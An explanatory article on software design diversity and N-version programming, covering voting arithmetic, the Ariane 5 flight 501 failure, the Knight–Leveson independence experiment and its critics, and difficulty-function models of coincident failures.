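# Design diversity and N-version programming against common-mode failure

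## Redundancy, common-mode failure and the idea of design diversity

Redundancy means giving a system more components than a task needs, so that the system still works when one breaks. An airliner has several flight computers, though one could fly it, and a nuclear reactor has several sets of instruments that can each trigger a shutdown. Engineers call each redundant path, hardware and software together, a channel. Redundancy works only if the channels do not all fail at the same time. Design diversity is an attempt to prevent such failures by designing the redundant components differently. In software, its best-known form is N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program, all the programs (the "versions") run on the same inputs, and a voter chooses the output.

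According to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), Charles Babbage was probably the first to recommend having two computers, by which he meant people, do the same calculation. Software engineers have studied how much a second answer of this kind protects against mistakes since the 1970s. The question has returned because a language model can write a second program, or check the first, for a small fraction of what a second team of programmers would cost. Whether this improves safety depends on whether the second model goes wrong on the same inputs as the first.

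### What copies protect against

Take three components that each fail with probability p on a given demand (an occasion on which the system has to act), and a voter that passes on any output that at least two of them share. The system fails if two or three components fail. Exactly two fail with probability 3p²(1 − p), since there are three ways to pick the pair and the remaining component has to work. All three fail with probability p³. Adding these gives

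3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

With p = 0.01 the result is 0.0003 − 0.000002 = 0.000298, or roughly one failure in 3,400 demands, where a single component would fail once in 100. So two extra copies reduce failures by a factor of about 34. At p = 0.001 the factor is about 334, which means that voting helps good components more than mediocre ones. At p = 0.5 it does nothing, and above that a majority is worse than a single component. (All of this takes the voter to be perfect.)

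Shutdown systems often use a pair of channels instead of a triple, and take the safe action whenever the two disagree. Such a pair is dangerous only if both channels fail, which has probability p², or 0.0001 in the example. This is about a third of the triple's failure probability. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) makes the same comparison. However, the pair also causes an unnecessary shutdown whenever one channel fails alone.

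Both calculations multiply p by p, which is valid only if failures are independent, meaning that one component's failure on an input leaves the probability of another's failure unchanged. Independence is often a fair approximation for wear and random breakdown, since a capacitor that fails in one computer does not affect the capacitor in the next. Even for hardware, though, Littlewood and colleagues think that complete independence rarely if ever occurs, and they regard the claim that one can build arbitrarily reliable systems out of arbitrarily unreliable parts as largely a mathematical curiosity.

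Redundancy helps much less if failures are even slightly dependent. Suppose that each component still fails with probability 0.01, but that 0.001 of this comes from a cause that makes all three fail together. The triple now fails with probability about 0.0012, four times the earlier figure, and adding more copies cannot bring this below 0.001.

A design fault is the extreme case of common-mode failure. The fault is in the drawing or the source code, so every copy has it, and when all the copies receive an input that triggers the fault, they all fail. The voter then receives three matching wrong answers, so the probability of system failure is p, the same as for a single component.

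Identical copies can still protect partly against design faults, because they rarely run in exactly the same internal state. Many software failures happen only in particular states of the operating system and the application, and two loosely synchronised machines may not reach those states together. Littlewood and colleagues cite operating records from Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers, in which pairs of loosely coupled copies survived 82% of the failures caused by software. They also describe an experiment in which Ammann and Knight slightly changed inputs that had made a program fail, then ran it again. The chance of failing again ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. Copies can therefore help against a design fault triggered only by a rare coincidence of conditions, but they are of little use when the trigger is a broad feature of the situation that every copy faces.

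### Ariane 5 flight 501

The European launcher Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996 and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) describes the cause in unusual detail. The launcher measured its attitude and movement with two inertial reference units, which had identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran in parallel as a standby so that the main computer could switch to it at once.

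Each unit ran a sensor-alignment routine that gives meaningful results only before lift-off. On Ariane 4, an earlier launcher, engineers had let this routine continue for about 40 seconds of flight so that they could resume a countdown quickly after a late hold. Ariane 5 did not need this, but its developers kept it for commonality. Ariane 5 also built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4. A variable related to that velocity grew too large for the software to convert to a 16-bit integer, and the attempt raised an exception. The specification required the unit's processor to shut down after any exception.

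The standby unit shut down first, 36.7 seconds into the sequence. The active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's press notice, described the failures as simultaneous. The main computer had no working unit to switch to. It interpreted a diagnostic bit pattern from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their extreme position, and aerodynamic loads then tore the launcher apart. The small difference in timing between the two units did not help, because both were on the same trajectory and therefore subject to the same excessive velocity.

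The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board described both units as still healthy when they switched off. It blamed a culture within the programme of addressing only random hardware failures. Stopping the affected unit and handing over to an identical one is sensible if those are the only failures that can occur. The developers had identified seven variables that could cause an overflow and protected four. They left the other three unprotected because they judged them to be physically limited or to have a large margin, and because they wanted to keep the processor's workload under 80%. That judgement was correct on Ariane 4 for the variable that later overflowed on Ariane 5.

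Different software in the standby unit might have saved the flight, since another team might have protected the conversion. But the project partners had jointly agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the units' specification, which also required the shutdown. A second team working from the same document would have inherited both mistakes, so diversity in the code alone looks like a partial defence at best. The Board recommended switching off the alignment routine after lift-off, having sensors keep sending their best available data, and testing the real equipment against realistic trajectories, among other measures, but it did not ask for a separately written second program.

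### Faults, failures and shared causes

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between failures, errors and faults. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, and it can lie dormant for years until an input activates it. On flight 501, the unprotected conversion was a fault that had been dormant on every Ariane 4 flight. The overflow was an error, and the failure occurred when the unit stopped delivering attitude data.

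The distinction matters for redundancy because the number of faults in a system is a poor guide to how often it fails. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study by Adams of problem reports from large IBM systems, in which a third of the reported faults were so "small" that each would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years. Removing one of these faults hardly changes a program's reliability, while removing one triggered by a common input may change it a lot.

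A program that fails on some input will fail on it every time (setting aside hidden differences in state), so its failure probability reflects uncertainty about which inputs arrive. This probability, p, is the chance that the next demand falls in the set of demands on which the program fails. Two programs fail together when the demand falls in the overlap of their two sets. The joint failure probability is p for identical copies, whose sets overlap completely, and zero for programs whose sets do not overlap. Failure independence is a particular case between these extremes, in which the probability of the overlap is exactly the product of the two programs' individual failure probabilities, pₐ × p_b. Writing the programs separately does not guarantee that value.

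Engineers have two names for the failures that defeat redundancy. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) defines common-cause failures as failures of several items, which would otherwise be considered independent, resulting from a single cause. In a common-mode failure, the items also fail in the same manner. Electropedia's *common mode failure* (2014), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, gives this definition, which comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Usage varies, though, and IADC Lexicon's *Common Mode Failures*, from a drilling-industry glossary, reproduces an ISO definition under which the items need only fail in the same way and the causes may differ.

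If a flood stops one channel from sending any output and makes another send random values, the result is a common-cause failure but not a common-mode failure, because the channels fail in different ways. The Flight 501 failure was both, because one condition made two units shut down in the same way.

When two or more versions fail on the same input, which is called a coincident failure, the effect on a majority voter depends on whether the wrong outputs match. If two of three versions produce the same wrong number, the voter will pass it on as the answer. If they produce two different wrong numbers, all three outputs disagree, and the voter can at least raise an alarm. The formula 3p² − 2p³ counts both cases alike. According to Avizienis and colleagues, faults with a common cause generally lead to similar errors, but unrelated faults sometimes do so too.

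### The N-version proposal

Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming in 1977 as a defence against faults that copying cannot remove. Their method starts from one specification, which defines the program's function, the cross-check points where the versions output results for comparison, the format of those results, the rule for comparing them and the response to a disagreement. Two or more groups then write versions without interacting, using different algorithms and programming languages. A supervising program runs all the versions, collects their results at the cross-check points and applies the decision rule, which may be a simple majority or something more elaborate.

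Chen and Avizienis based N-version programming on the conjecture that independent programming efforts "will greatly reduce the probability of identical software faults" in two or more versions. In 1984, Avizienis added that combining versions that had not gone through the usual verification and validation testing might lower costs while raising reliability.

Design diversity was attractive partly because testing can show so little about a single program. Littlewood and colleagues calculated that 99% confidence that a program fails on no more than one demand in 1,000 requires about 4,600 demands without a failure, and that one in 10,000 requires about 46,000. At the same rate, one in a million would take about 4.6 million. Suppose instead that two versions have each passed the 4,600-demand test, and that the system fails only when both versions fail. One could then multiply 0.001 by 0.001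 and claim one failure in a million demands after about 9,200 demands of testing, but only if the versions' failures were independent.

Bishop distinguishes the conjecture that independent development produces different faults, and so makes coincident failures less likely, from the "much stronger assumption" that the versions' failures are statistically independent. The conjecture does not imply the assumption, but the two are easy to confuse because both use the word "independent". Teams that never speak are independent in the everyday sense, but Littlewood and colleagues point out that this describes only the process of writing the programs. Different processes may lead to different code, and different code may fail on different inputs, but neither step is guaranteed. Versions with no identical faults can still fail on the same input.

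The common specification is another weak point, as the Ariane case suggests. Bishop reports an experiment with three versions of a reactor shutdown program in which only 12 of the 104 faults found came from the specification. Of the 18 faults that remained after acceptance testing, 10 came from the specification. Testing had removed most of the individual programmers' mistakes but few of the faults that came from the shared specification.

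None of this refutes the conjecture as Chen and Avizienis worded it, because programs written by separate teams may well share far fewer faults than copies, which share all of them. But the reliability calculations depend on the stronger assumption that the versions fail independently, which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested in 1986 with 27 separately written programs and rejected.

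## The Knight–Leveson experiment of 1986

Engineers were already relying on separately written programs when John Knight, of the University of Virginia, and Nancy Leveson, of the University of California at Irvine, set out to test whether such programs fail independently. Their journal paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published in January 1986, mentions one pair of programs that controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 and another that controlled railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden. Earlier experiments had not settled the question. In two of them, the researchers had accepted an output as correct whenever both versions produced it, so they could not have noticed a shared mistake. Other researchers had found common faults but had not designed their experiments to test independence statistically.

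### One specification, 27 programs

The programmers were students in graduate and senior-level computer science classes, nine at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine. Of the 26 whose questionnaires survive, fourteen were working on bachelor's degrees, eight on master's degrees and four on doctorates, and most had worked in computing for only a few months. Each student wrote one program in Pascal. On average they spent about 5 hours reading the specification, 16 on design and 27 on debugging and testing.

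The task, known as the "launch interceptor" problem, was a small piece of an anti-missile system and originally came from an aerospace company. The program receives up to 100 points on a plane, which represent radar echoes, and checks them against 15 geometric conditions. One condition is that some three consecutive points form a triangle larger than a given area. Other inputs specify which conditions matter and how to combine them, and the program then determines whether to launch an interceptor.

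An earlier three-version study at the Research Triangle Institute had used the same problem and found ambiguities in its specification, so Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification to remove them. The earlier study had also produced false disagreements, because versions that did the same calculation in a different order got slightly different numbers. To prevent this, the new specification supplied a function that compares two numbers to six significant digits and required the students to use it for every comparison of real numbers.

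The students knew the experiment's purpose and had been told not to discuss it with one another, though they could consult textbooks or mathematicians. They sent questions by email, and if a question exposed a general flaw in the specification, every programmer received the answer. Each programmer had 15 worked examples for debugging, and the finished program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. The two researchers generated a different set of cases for each program, because a common set would have tended to remove the same faults from all of them.

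Between May and September 1984, fifteen computers ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs. The correct answers came from a 28th program, the "gold" version, which the Research Triangle Institute had already run on several million cases. For each input, a program had to produce 241 true-or-false values: a 15-by-15 matrix, a list of 15 entries and the launch decision. It failed if any value differed from the gold version's or if it raised an exception, such as by trying to take the square root of a negative number. This comparison could not detect a fault common to all 28 programs, but detecting one would only have increased the number of shared failures.

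Individually, the programs were reliable. Six of them never failed, 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the worst succeeded on 99.03%. Most were more reliable than their programmers had guessed. Each input represented an unusual event on the radar. Assuming one such event every ten minutes, Knight and Leveson estimated that a million inputs corresponded to about twenty years of operation.

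### The test of independence

Let p₁ to p₂₇ be the failure probabilities of the individual programs, which Knight and Leveson estimated by dividing each program's failures by one million. If the programs fail independently, the probability that none of them fails on a given input is

P0 = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

The probability that exactly one fails is a sum with one term for each program. The term for program 1 is p₁ times the probability that the other 26 all succeed, and this second factor is P0/(1 − p₁). So

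P1 = P0·p₁/(1 − p₁) + P0·p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + P0·p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇).

What remains is the probability that two or more fail together:

Pmore = 1 − P0 − P1.

The paper does not list these intermediate values, but its failure counts give P0 ≈ 0.981165, P1 ≈ 0.018708 and Pmore ≈ 0.000127. Independence therefore predicts about 127 coincident failures in a million inputs. (The paper's own test statistic implies 126, and the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) also gives 127.) In the experiment, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the prediction.

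To check that this could not be luck, Knight and Leveson used the fact that, under independence, the number K of coincident failures in n inputs follows a binomial distribution, which for large n is close to a normal curve. They then calculated how many standard deviations separated the observed K from the expected value:

z = (K − n·Pmore) / √(n·Pmore(1 − Pmore)).

With n = 1,000,000 and K = 1,255, the numerator is about 1,130 and the denominator about 11.2, and the paper reports z = 100.51. Any value above 2.33 would reject independence at the 99% confidence level. Shape of Code points out that the normal approximation has problems when probabilities are this close to zero, but z is too far above the threshold for that to matter.

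The factor of ten is also an average, and the excess is much greater when more versions fail on the same input. The observed numbers in the table below are from the paper, and the expected numbers are calculated from its failure counts.

| Versions failing on the same input | Inputs observed | Inputs expected under independence |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 2 | 551 | about 126 |
| Exactly 3 | 343 | about 0.45 |
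| 4 to 8 | 361 | about 0.001 |
| Total | 1,255 | about 127 |

On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed at once. About a fifth of all failures occurred on inputs where at least one other program also failed. If the programs had failed independently, the share would have been little more than 1%.

The reliability of a voting system depends on how often a majority of its versions fail. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for a single version and 0.00004 for a group of three, so voting reduced failures by a factor of somewhat under 20. By calculation, if the same programs had failed independently, the average group of three would have failed about once in a million inputs, an improvement of more than 600 times. Assuming independence would therefore have overstated the reliability of a typical group by a factor of more than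 30. Les Hatton, a software researcher, later argued that gains of this kind can be worth having even without independence.

Habits learned at a single university do not explain the common faults in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, because every one of those faults involved programs from both universities. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. If the two versions had failed independently, less than one shared failure would be expected. Influences common to both campuses, such as the standard way of teaching geometry or programming, remain a possible explanation.

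### Shared and unshared faults

The 27 programs contained 45 faults, and roughly half of them involved two or more programs. The version that failed most often had only three faults but failed 9,656 times, while another version had seven faults and failed 883 times.

The unshared faults that Knight and Leveson describe are ordinary slips. In one program, a function did not set its result on one of the paths through it, so it returned whatever value was in that memory location. The leftover value was not always acceptable, and the program failed 607 times as a result. Another programmer called a function that takes the coordinates of three points and typed y[i] instead of y[j], which gave the second point the first point's vertical position and caused 1,297 failures. A fault that causes a failure once in about 770 random inputs has a 77% chance of going undetected in an acceptance test of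 200.

The shared faults were subtler. Several launch conditions require the program to compare angles, and four of the 27 programmers compared their cosines instead. This works in exact arithmetic because no two angles between 0 and 180 degrees have the same cosine. However, the cosine hardly changes near either end of that range, and the comparison function used only six significant digits. For example, it would treat angles of 3.1411 and 3.1413 radians, both just short of 180 degrees, as different, but their cosines, −0.99999988 and −0.99999996, as equal. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in the affected versions, but it made more than one of them fail on only eight inputs, so a shared misconception does not necessarily produce many coincident failures.

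The other shared fault concerned whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can test this by measuring the angle at one point between the lines to the other two. The points are on a line if the angle is zero, which means the other two lie in the same direction, or if it is 180 degrees, which means the chosen point lies between them. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This omission caused one version to fail 231 times and another to fail 37 times, and the first version also failed on all 37 of the inputs that made the second fail. The counts differ so much because the rest of each program affected which inputs exposed the omission.

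Knight and Leveson attributed the cosine fault to a poor understanding of numerical analysis and the straight-line fault to a poor understanding of geometry. In their opinion, none of the common faults came from an ambiguity, inconsistency or gap in the specification. Programmers working separately went wrong in the same places even though their instructions were apparently sound, unlike in the Ariane case, where a second team would have inherited mistakes from its instructions.

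Programs could fail together even when their programmers had made different mistakes. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced the failures to the code and found two patterns. In some cases, programmers had made equivalent logical errors, which suggests that parts of the problem were harder than others. In other cases, seemingly unrelated errors in different parts of the programs caused failures on the same inputs, which Knight and Leveson recall finding puzzling. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson attribute these correlated failures to special cases among the inputs that cause difficulty in several parts of the solution. Three points on a line could plausibly be such a case, since they form a triangle with no area and make an extreme angle.

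The inputs on which these programs fail also form compact regions, at least in the examples drawn so far. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) includes a paper in which Knight and Paul Ammann mapped cross-sections of the failure regions of two faults by varying two coordinates and holding the rest fixed. They spaced the test points 0.2 units apart for one fault and a millionth of a unit apart for the other. At those resolutions both regions were solid, meaning that the program failed everywhere inside the boundary, so two programs whose regions overlap would fail together on a block of neighbouring inputs.

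### The objections and the replies

The experiment drew protests from Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and from his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Nearly five years after first presenting their results, Knight and Leveson published a reply that quotes the criticisms and answers them one by one.

Avizienis dismissed the participants as "classroom programmers" and noted that the students in a later experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had worked in pairs over a summer, on full-time pay. Knight and Leveson conceded that using students was a weakness, but one that all the university experiments shared, and they could not see why pay or a summer schedule would make people less likely to repeat each other's mistakes. They thought it reasonable to suppose that students' errors would be more random than professionals'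 errors, so an experiment with professionals might find more coincident failures. One Irvine participant had more than ten years of professional experience, and that person's program had faults whose failures correlated with those of a Virginia student who had none, but a single case does not settle the effect of experience. Shape of Code suggests that the programs failed more often than those in some later studies because students wrote them. Even if that is true, a program's failure rate does not determine how its failures overlap with another's.

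The programs were also small, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Avizienis contrasted the six-page specification with the 64 pages that his UCLA programmers had received, and argued that so small a problem left little room for diversity. Knight and Leveson replied that both problems are tiny by industrial standards, under which even a medium-sized program has 50,000 lines or more. They also said their specification was shorter because it stated only what the program should do, whereas the UCLA one prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which forces the versions to resemble each other. Their point about diversity seems right to me, but it does not make the experiment informative about large systems. They accepted that limit in the original paper, noting that many faults in large systems arise where components connect. They added that few projects could afford to duplicate a whole system anyway,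 so they would probably duplicate only small critical functions.

Joseph objected that 200 acceptance cases were far too few for life-critical software and that random inputs were unacceptable. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedures would not suffice for such software. But the students had already tested their own programs, and the 200 cases served only to screen out versions unfit for the experiment. The million inputs simulated the software in use and followed a distribution that people at Boeing considered realistic. The numerical results do depend on that distribution, and a different one would not have produced the same tenfold excess.

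Kelly implied that more thorough testing would have removed the shared faults. Knight and Leveson answered that every N-version experiment they knew of had found related faults, regardless of how the versions were tested. They cited a study of eight versions by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. They also cited the UCLA experiment itself, whose researchers removed 82 faults before acceptance, including one identical pair. Testing after acceptance found only five more faults, two of them identical. These numbers are too small to prove much, but they are consistent with the reactor experiment that Bishop reported, in which testing missed most of the specification faults.

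Avizienis's main complaint was that the 1986 experiment had tested a casual development process instead of the one he describes in *Software Fault Tolerance* (Avizienis 1990), which has diversity requirements, communication protocols and rules to isolate the teams. He conjectured that a rigorous process would have eliminated most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the method as Avizienis had published it, which was to write N versions independently. They said their communication rules were the same as UCLA's, and some of their programmers were 3,000 miles apart. They also defended the quality of their versions, which failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in an earlier experiment by Kelly, although they admitted that Kelly may have picked difficult inputs.

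Neither side had a controlled comparison of two development methods on the same problem, which would have settled this objection. Brilliant and colleagues concluded from their analysis of the faults that minor changes in the development environment would not do much to reduce correlated failures. That counts against small procedural differences as an explanation, but the analysis did not test whether a substantially different process would help.

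The critics also claimed that the UCLA experiment contradicted the result, because identical faults were rare among its six versions. Knight and Leveson found no sign that anyone had tested those versions for independence. The UCLA papers counted faults but did not report failure rates, and different faults can produce coincident failures. A NASA-led group that included Kelly did collect the relevant data, from 20 other programs, and also rejected independence.

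Joseph also disputed the definition of failure. In his view, an N-version system fails only if a majority of its versions produce similar errors, since otherwise the voter detects the disagreement. Knight and Leveson answered that a system has also failed if it produces no output when one is needed, and that by Joseph's definition a program that always aborts would be perfectly reliable. Joseph's distinction is important for a shutdown system that can safely stop when its versions disagree. It makes less difference in this experiment, because each of the 241 outputs is either true or false, so two programs that are wrong about the same output give the same wrong answer. A second vote on the programs' outputs, taken element by element, gave results identical to the published ones.

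Avizienis objected to the word "experiment" because it implies a repeatable procedure. But Knight and Leveson's paper includes the whole specification and describes the procedure in detail. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026).

### What Knight and Leveson concluded

The conclusion was narrower than much of the dispute suggests. Knight and Leveson rejected the independence assumption for one particular problem and said explicitly that they did not know whether the result would extend to other programs. They warned that a calculation based on independence may overstate how reliable an N-version system is, but they did not claim to have shown that the technique is useless or that engineers should avoid it altogether.

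Knight and Leveson narrowed their practical advice between drafts. A preprint recommends deferring the use of N-version programming in crucial systems until further evidence is available. The journal version, which they quote in their reply, limits this advice to systems whose reliability analysis assumes independent failures. They remained sceptical, and knew of no demonstration that N-version programming could guarantee the standard set by American aviation rules, which require failures of critical systems to be "extremely improbable", in practice no more than one in a billion hours of flight. It was not their first choice for improving safety, and they complained that almost nobody had compared it with spending the same money on better testing or formal verification.

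Hardware designers search for failure modes that separate designs share, and change the designs to remove them. Knight and Leveson thought that software might need an equivalent practice. They also accepted that using more versions might still achieve a required reliability, provided that engineers predict that reliability with a model that includes coincident errors. Eckhardt and Lee had published such a model in 1985.

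## Why separately written programs fail on the same inputs

Separately written programs can fail together simply because some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others, even if the programmers never communicate and the specification is sound. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) uses this idea to give a formula for how often two versions fail on the same input.

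### The difficulty function

A team could write many different programs to a given specification, some more likely than others. The difficulty function θ(x) is the probability that a program drawn at random from this population fails on input x. If θ(x) = 0.1, then on average one in ten programs drawn this way gets x wrong. Inputs also arrive at random, some more often than others, and averaging θ over them gives E[θ], the probability that a random program fails on a random input.

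Hiring two teams that work in isolation corresponds to drawing two programs from the population independently. Each fails on x with probability θ(x), so both fail on x with probability θ(x)². The average of this over all inputs is E[θ²]. Since the variance of θ is by definition E[θ²] − (E[θ])²,

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the probability that two versions would fail together if they failed independently. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that can arise is equally hard. Otherwise, the average pair fails together more often than independent versions would.

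Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, with θ = 0.1, and the rest are easy, with θ = 0.0001. A single version then fails with probability

0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011.

Squaring this gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, the joint failure probability under independence. The model gives

0.01 × 0.1² + 0.99 × 0.0001² ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻⁴,

which is about 83 times higher. Almost all of it comes from the hard inputs.

The versions in this example do not influence each other, but to someone who doesn't know the input, the first version's failure is evidence that the input was hard. About 91% of a version's failures occur on the hard 1% of inputs, so the chance that the second version also fails rises from 0.0011 to about 0.091. Someone who already knew the input would learn nothing about the second version from the first one's failure. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins that each land tails with probability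 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25.

The model already assumes perfect isolation between the teams, which Littlewood and colleagues say advocates of design diversity might consider an unattainable ideal. So the stricter isolation rules that Avizienis wanted could not have produced independent failures by themselves. A more rigorous process might still have helped by making programs less likely to fail on the hard inputs. High average reliability doesn't guarantee independence either, because independence depends on how much θ, the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input, varies between inputs. A population of very reliable programs may still have nearly all its failures on a few inputs.

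### What makes an input hard

Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives the example of a fly-by-wire aircraft landing in severe wind shear. Every team would find it harder to program a correct response to that situation than to level flight in calm air. He also describes a similar model for hardware, which R. P. Hughes developed apparently without knowing of Eckhardt and Lee's work. If one of two emergency cooling pumps fails to start, the conditions are probably stressful for pumps of that type, so the other pump is more likely to fail too. In the worst case, all such pumps fail in some environments and none fail in others, so the second pump adds no protection.

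The difficulty θ(x) can be high for reasons unrelated to what programmers find confusing. Bishop describes one such reason, error masking, which he and his colleagues found while studying pairs of faults in reactor-protection programs. Suppose a program outputs true if at least one of several conditions is true. If it wrongly evaluates one condition as false, the output changes only when all the others are false.

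Suppose the other conditions are all false on 10% of inputs, and two programs make internal mistakes independently, each on 1% of inputs. Each program then produces a wrong output on 0.1% of inputs. The probability that both fail on the same input is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵, ten times the product of their failure rates. In the model, θ is 0.01 on a tenth of the inputs and zero on the rest.

The launch interceptor problem that Knight and Leveson used contains many operations of this kind. Bishop reports an analysis in which masking could make coincident failures 10 to 100 times as frequent as independence predicts. Part of the tenfold excess in their experiment may therefore come from the logic of the problem rather than from shared misconceptions. But masking cannot explain all dependent failures, because later experiments found them in problems where little masking was possible.

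### Adding more versions

The formula for a two-out-of-three majority, 3p² − 2p³, still holds for each input if θ(x) replaces p. In the example above, a majority fails on a hard input with probability 0.028, so the average over all inputs is about 2.8 × 10⁻⁴. Voting therefore reduces failures by a factor of about four, whereas it would reduce them by a factor of about 300 if the programs failed independently.

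Eckhardt and Lee calculated how many versions a majority-voted system might need. They had almost no data on θ, so they assumed a distribution they thought plausible. In it, all programs were correct on about 99% of inputs, no input caused more than 10% of programs to fail, and a single version failed with probability 0.0002. Bringing the system's failure probability below one in a billion took seventeen versions under this distribution, compared with five if versions failed independently.

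Adding versions can make the system more likely to fail. If 60% of programs fail on some input, a majority of three versions fails on it with probability 0.648, and a majority of five with probability 0.683. With enough versions, the majority is almost certain to fail on that input. As the number of versions grows, the system's failure probability approaches the proportion of inputs on which more than half of all programs fail, plus half the proportion on which exactly half fail. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, the failure probability was lowest with seven versions and rose when more were added. Voting is still at least as good as a single version, on average, if there is no input on which more than half of the programs fail.

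### Forced diversity

So far, both versions come from the same population, and any differences between them arise by chance. Engineers call this natural or unforced diversity. Under forced diversity, a project manager requires the teams to work differently, for example with different languages, design methods or tests. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to this case. Development methods A and B each have a difficulty function, θA and θB, because a method changes which programs a team is likely to write. One version from each method gives

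P(both fail) = E[θA θB] = E[θA] E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard under method A tend to be easier than average under method B, and the versions then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose the numbers are the same as in the example, but the 1% of inputs that are hard for method A are different from the 1% that are hard for method B. Each version still fails with probability 0.0011. Both versions fail with probability 0.1 × 0.0001 on the 2% of inputs that are hard for one method, and 0.0001 × 0.0001 on the other 98%. The total probability that both fail is 2.1 × 10⁻⁷, about a sixth of the figure for independence and less than a four-hundredth of the figure for two versions from the same method.

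This result is very sensitive to the assumption that the hard inputs do not overlap at all:

| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Probability that both versions fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.17 times |
| 1% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | equal |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 times |
| 50% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 41 times |
| 100% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 83 times |

If the two sets of hard inputs were unrelated, they would overlap by 1%. Reducing the overlap from 100% to 10% removes about nine tenths of the joint failures, but it still leaves about ten times as many as a calculation assuming independence would give.

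Forced differences between versions help only if they change which inputs are hard. A programmer who forgets that three points can lie on a line and form an angle of 180 degrees will presumably forget it in both Ada and Pascal. Bishop found that programming language had little effect on how often versions shared faults from the specification or the design, although strongly typed languages seemed to produce fewer faults overall. Solving the geometry in a different way might help more, if the special cases then occur on different inputs.

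Because (θA − θB)² cannot be negative, E[θA θB] is at most the average of E[θA²] and E[θB²]. A mixed pair is therefore never worse than the average of the two unmixed pairs, AA and BB. It can still be worse than the better of them. If method B produces poor programs, they may fail on A's hard inputs more often than A's own programs do, even though B's worst inputs are elsewhere. Littlewood and colleagues also point out that two mediocre methods with very different weaknesses may beat any pair built from the two best methods. The guarantee about the average does not hold for majority voting. Littlewood and Miller constructed cases in which three equally good methods do worse than one method used three times.

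Negative covariance has limited empirical support. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the Knight–Leveson data and a negative one in data from Knight and Ammann's experiment on deliberately planted errors. Detecting the negative correlation took 13 programs from one method and 29 from the other, which no real project would have. Littlewood and colleagues call the second case rather contrived. They think that difficulty functions in practice probably differ but remain positively correlated, so forced diversity should usually beat unforced diversity without achieving independence.

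### Shared tests and shared clarifications

Both models describe finished programs, but testing changes programs, and using the same tests can make them more alike. Popov and Littlewood (2004) added testing to the model in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*. They assume that testers notice every failure and correctly fix its cause. The versions still fail independently on any given input if each has its own randomly generated set of tests, but not if they share one set, because a fault that the tests miss in one version is likely to survive in the other too.

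Suppose that 10% of untested programs fail on some input x, that a set of tests removes the fault only if it contains x, and that half of the possible sets contain x. After testing, a version fails on x with probability 0.05. If two versions are tested with separate sets, both fail on x with probability 0.05² = 0.0025. If they share a set, it omits x half the time, and both versions then fail with probability 0.1² = 0.01. The overall probability that both fail is therefore 0.005, twice as high as with separate tests, even though each version is just as reliable. Knight and Leveson avoided some of this effect by giving each program different acceptance tests.

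Popov and Littlewood recommend running both sets of tests on both versions when tests are expensive to write but cheap to run, since this removes more faults from each version. Keeping the sets separate makes sense when running the tests is the main cost. With forced diversity, sharing tests could in theory help, but nobody knows under what conditions.

Back-to-back testing, which only compares the versions' outputs, is riskier than checking them against known answers. It is popular because nobody has to know the right answer. Disagreements expose faults that affect one version, but if two versions always give the same wrong answer when they fail together, testers will never see those failures. In this worst case, testing makes each version more reliable while the probability that both fail stays the same.

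Clarifications have a similar effect. When one team discovers an ambiguity, the manager may send the same explanation to every team, as Knight and Leveson did for general flaws. Popov and Littlewood treat this as a common test on part of the input space. A wrong explanation would introduce the same mistake into every version. Keeping each team's questions private would prevent this, but the other teams could then misread ambiguities that were already known.

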